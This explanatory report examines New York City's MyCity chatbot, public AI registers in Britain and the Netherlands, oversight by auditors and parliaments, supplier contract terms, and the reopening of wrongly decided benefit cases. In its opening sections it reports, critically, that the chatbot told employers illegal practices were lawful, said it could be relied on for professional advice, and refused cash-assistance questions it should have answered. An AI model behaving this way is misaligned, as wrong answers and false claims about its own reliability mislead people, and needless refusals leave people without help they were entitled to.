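New York City kept its MyCity chatbot running for 22 months after journalists reported its errors. The city launched it in the fall of 2023 to answer business owners' questions. In March 2024, The Markup and THE CITY reported that it told employers they could take workers' tips and told shops they could refuse cash, both of which are illegal.

Eric Adams, the mayor at the time, said his staff would fix the problems while the chatbot stayed online, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024). The city put a more prominent warning on the page against using the answers as legal or professional advice. When reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes.

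In March 2025 the city extended the chatbot to general city services. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (December 30, 2025) found that the chatbot declined to answer questions about cash assistance, saying that it covered only city government topics. The technology office's own review listed 48 questions that the chatbot should have answered. It failed to answer 23 of them, including five about childcare. The chatbot gave no useful answer to "any summer camp park program for kid 5 year old" but gave a detailed one when auditors tidied the word order. The auditors noted that such failures may most affect people with learning disabilities or those who speak English as a second language.

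The technology office replied that the chatbot was more than 95 percent accurate and that negative feedback came to about 2.25 percent of responses. The auditors recalculated accuracy for August 2025 using all the questions people had asked and got 84.8 to 92.7 percent. They also noted that the office had left out answers it classed as having "room for improvement".

The city's and the auditors' figures for negative feedback were even further apart. In July and August people asked more than 2,200 questions and rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The city's method divides 50 by 2,200, which gives about 2.3 percent, while the auditors divided 50 by 70 and got 71 percent. The city's method counts every unrated answer as satisfactory, and the auditors' figure covers only the 3 percent of answers that people rated. Neither figure measures accuracy, and an expert review of 300 random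 conversations would have been more informative than either.

The office rejected all seven of the auditors' recommendations. One was to run structured tests to find the chatbot's flaws, which the office said it already did. As evidence, it supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test. It had no plans to move the chatbot out of its test phase.

A change of mayor and a budget gap ended the chatbot. In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called it "functionally unusable" and put its cost at about half a million dollars. A member of his transition team had seen the newsrooms' coverage and suggested shutting it down to save money. The city had taken it down by February 4, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). If traffic and accuracy had stayed at their summer 2025 levels throughout those 22 months, people would have asked about 24,000 questions, and between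 1,800 and 3,700 of those questions would not have received an accurate answer.

### Registers, auditors and parliaments

Outsiders can check only the systems they know about. In a follow-up audit in August 2026, the New York State Comptroller found that New York City still had no complete inventory of its AI tools and no formal process for public complaints. Agencies reported their own tools, and some risk assessments were voluntary (Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026)). According to Smart Cities Dive, the city also had not finished its procedures for monitoring accuracy and bias. City law required the city to set up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June to handle complaints, but by September the city had announced only that it had budgeted for six positions.

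Britain has a public register built on the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, which the government introduced in 2021. The government made publication mandatory for central departments in 2024, though no statute requires it. The register grew from 33 records at the time of a 2025 parliamentary report to 125 in March 2026, and officials admitted that some systems were still missing, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government use of data analytics to tackle fraud ‘underdeveloped’, say MPs* (2026). Only 11 records mentioned fraud.

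DWP has published 12 records on the register. Trendall reports that the one for its Universal Credit advances model appeared years after the model went into use, and that the department withheld information in 17 fields, saying it could help fraudsters. That reason is plausible for the indicators the model uses, but much weaker for the quantity of data and the data-sharing agreements, which were among the details withheld. People can complain to a regulator if they think a department has wrongly refused a freedom of information request, but they have no such route for information withheld from the register. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, warns that departments risk "marking their own homework".

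The Netherlands has had a national algorithm register since 2022. In 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines government spending, found that agencies had entered only about 5 percent of the AI systems they reported using. When a register depends on agencies to list their own systems, an auditor needs to compare it with contracts and budgets to find the systems they left out.

Auditors and parliamentary committees can demand documents that journalists can't. In Britain the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who scrutinise public spending, concluded that DWP had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning", and the department then promised to publish its analysis of bias (Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee*). That led to the 2025 fairness assessment, four years after the model's launch. The committee later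 held hearings, following the National Audit Office's *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025). In July 2026 the department sent the committee an assessment of the model's effectiveness, which the committee published in September (Department for Work and Pensions (2026)).

The same institutions also push for more automation. The advances model exists partly because the National Audit Office reported in 2020 that the online service was vulnerable to fraud, with about 100,000 suspect claims in 18 months. In its March 2026 report, *Government use of data analytics on error and fraud*, the committee criticised the government for poor transparency and for a lack of ambition in using new technology against fraud. An agency shouldn't assume that a satisfied auditor has checked for wrongful denials, because the auditor may have been checking for lost money.

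### What the contract must allow

Few of these checks are possible if the supplier controls the model and the records. A 2025 White House memo on buying AI directs federal agencies to write regular monitoring into their contracts, and to require a return to an earlier version if a new one falls short. Ho and colleagues note that state rules are usually weaker. California requires a review after technology contracts above $500,000, but the form has only yes-or-no boxes about whether the work met its deadlines, budget and other contract requirements.

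A benefits agency should ask for at least these terms:

- The supplier names the exact model version, gives 90 days' notice before changing it, and keeps the old version available until the agency has finished its tests. The right to go back is worthless once the supplier has retired the old model.
- The agency holds complete logs on its own systems, in a format that other software can read, and keeps them when the contract ends.
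- Auditors, regulators and courts may test the live version and publish what they find.
- The agency may pause the system at any time without penalty.
- The supplier reports serious faults within a day, including those that other customers discover.

The agency also has to enforce the contract terms. New York City paid one MyCity contractor $2.5 million under contracts that called for detailed project plans and cost estimates. The auditors asked for these documents repeatedly over many months, but the technology office produced no evidence that the contractor had delivered them. An agency should pay for each stage only after receiving the test results, logs or documents.

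### Reopening past cases

Pausing a system protects future claimants but does not help earlier ones. Britain is now correcting a fault in Carer's Allowance, a benefit for people who look after someone disabled. From April 2015 to September 2025, DWP's guidance on averaging irregular earnings did not match the law, so DWP told some carers to repay money they didn't owe. A chatbot that retrieved that guidance would have repeated the error with a correct citation.

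The reassessment began on April 13, 2026, according to the UK Parliament's *Progress on responding to the recommendations from the Independent Review* (2026). The department expects to review more than 200,000 cases and to reduce, cancel or refund the debts of about 25,000 carers. It has £75 million over three years, or at most £375 per case. Most carers don't need to do anything because the department already has the information it needs. According to Carers UK, the department won't ask for the difference if a review finds that someone owed more than it thought.

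Some older records no longer exist because data protection law limits how long the department may keep them. Carers whose records are gone will have to fill in an online form, which the department hopes to open in late 2026. Like people who never appeal, many won't know that their debt was wrong. An agency can reduce this problem by deleting sensitive documents on schedule but keeping a short record of each decision, with the amounts, the version of the rules used and a way to reach the person.

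Reopening past decisions can also involve only a few cases. DWP withdrew almost 200 fraud penalties issued between 2023 and 2025 because of procedural errors and insufficient evidence (Civil Service World's *DWP gives back thousands of pounds in wrongly-collected fraud penalties* (2026)).

When an agency finds a fault in a language model system, it can proceed in this order:

1. Suspend collection of every debt the fault may have caused, before anyone knows how many are wrong.
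2. Use the log to find when the fault began and which versions and documents were involved.
3. Search for every case it could have touched. Then have staff read 300 random cases from those the search left out. If the search excluded 180,000 cases and the 300 are clean, up to about 1,800 affected people could still be among them, so the agency should also invite people to come forward.
4. Redo the cases with the corrected rule or document. An official should confirm each changed result, and nobody should end up worse off because of the agency's mistake.
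5. Pay what is owed, correct the database, and write to everyone whose case staff reviewed, including those whose result stands, with a new right to appeal.
6. Publish the number of cases reviewed, changed and still waiting. DWP has promised two parliamentary committees an update on its Carer's Allowance reforms every six months.

People who got wrong advice from a chatbot are the hardest to reach, because most never gave a name. The agency can post a notice of the error and the correct rule where the chatbot used to be, ask food banks and advice charities to pass it on, and contact anyone who left contact details. Where the law allows backdating, the agency should treat a late application as if it had arrived on the day of the conversation.
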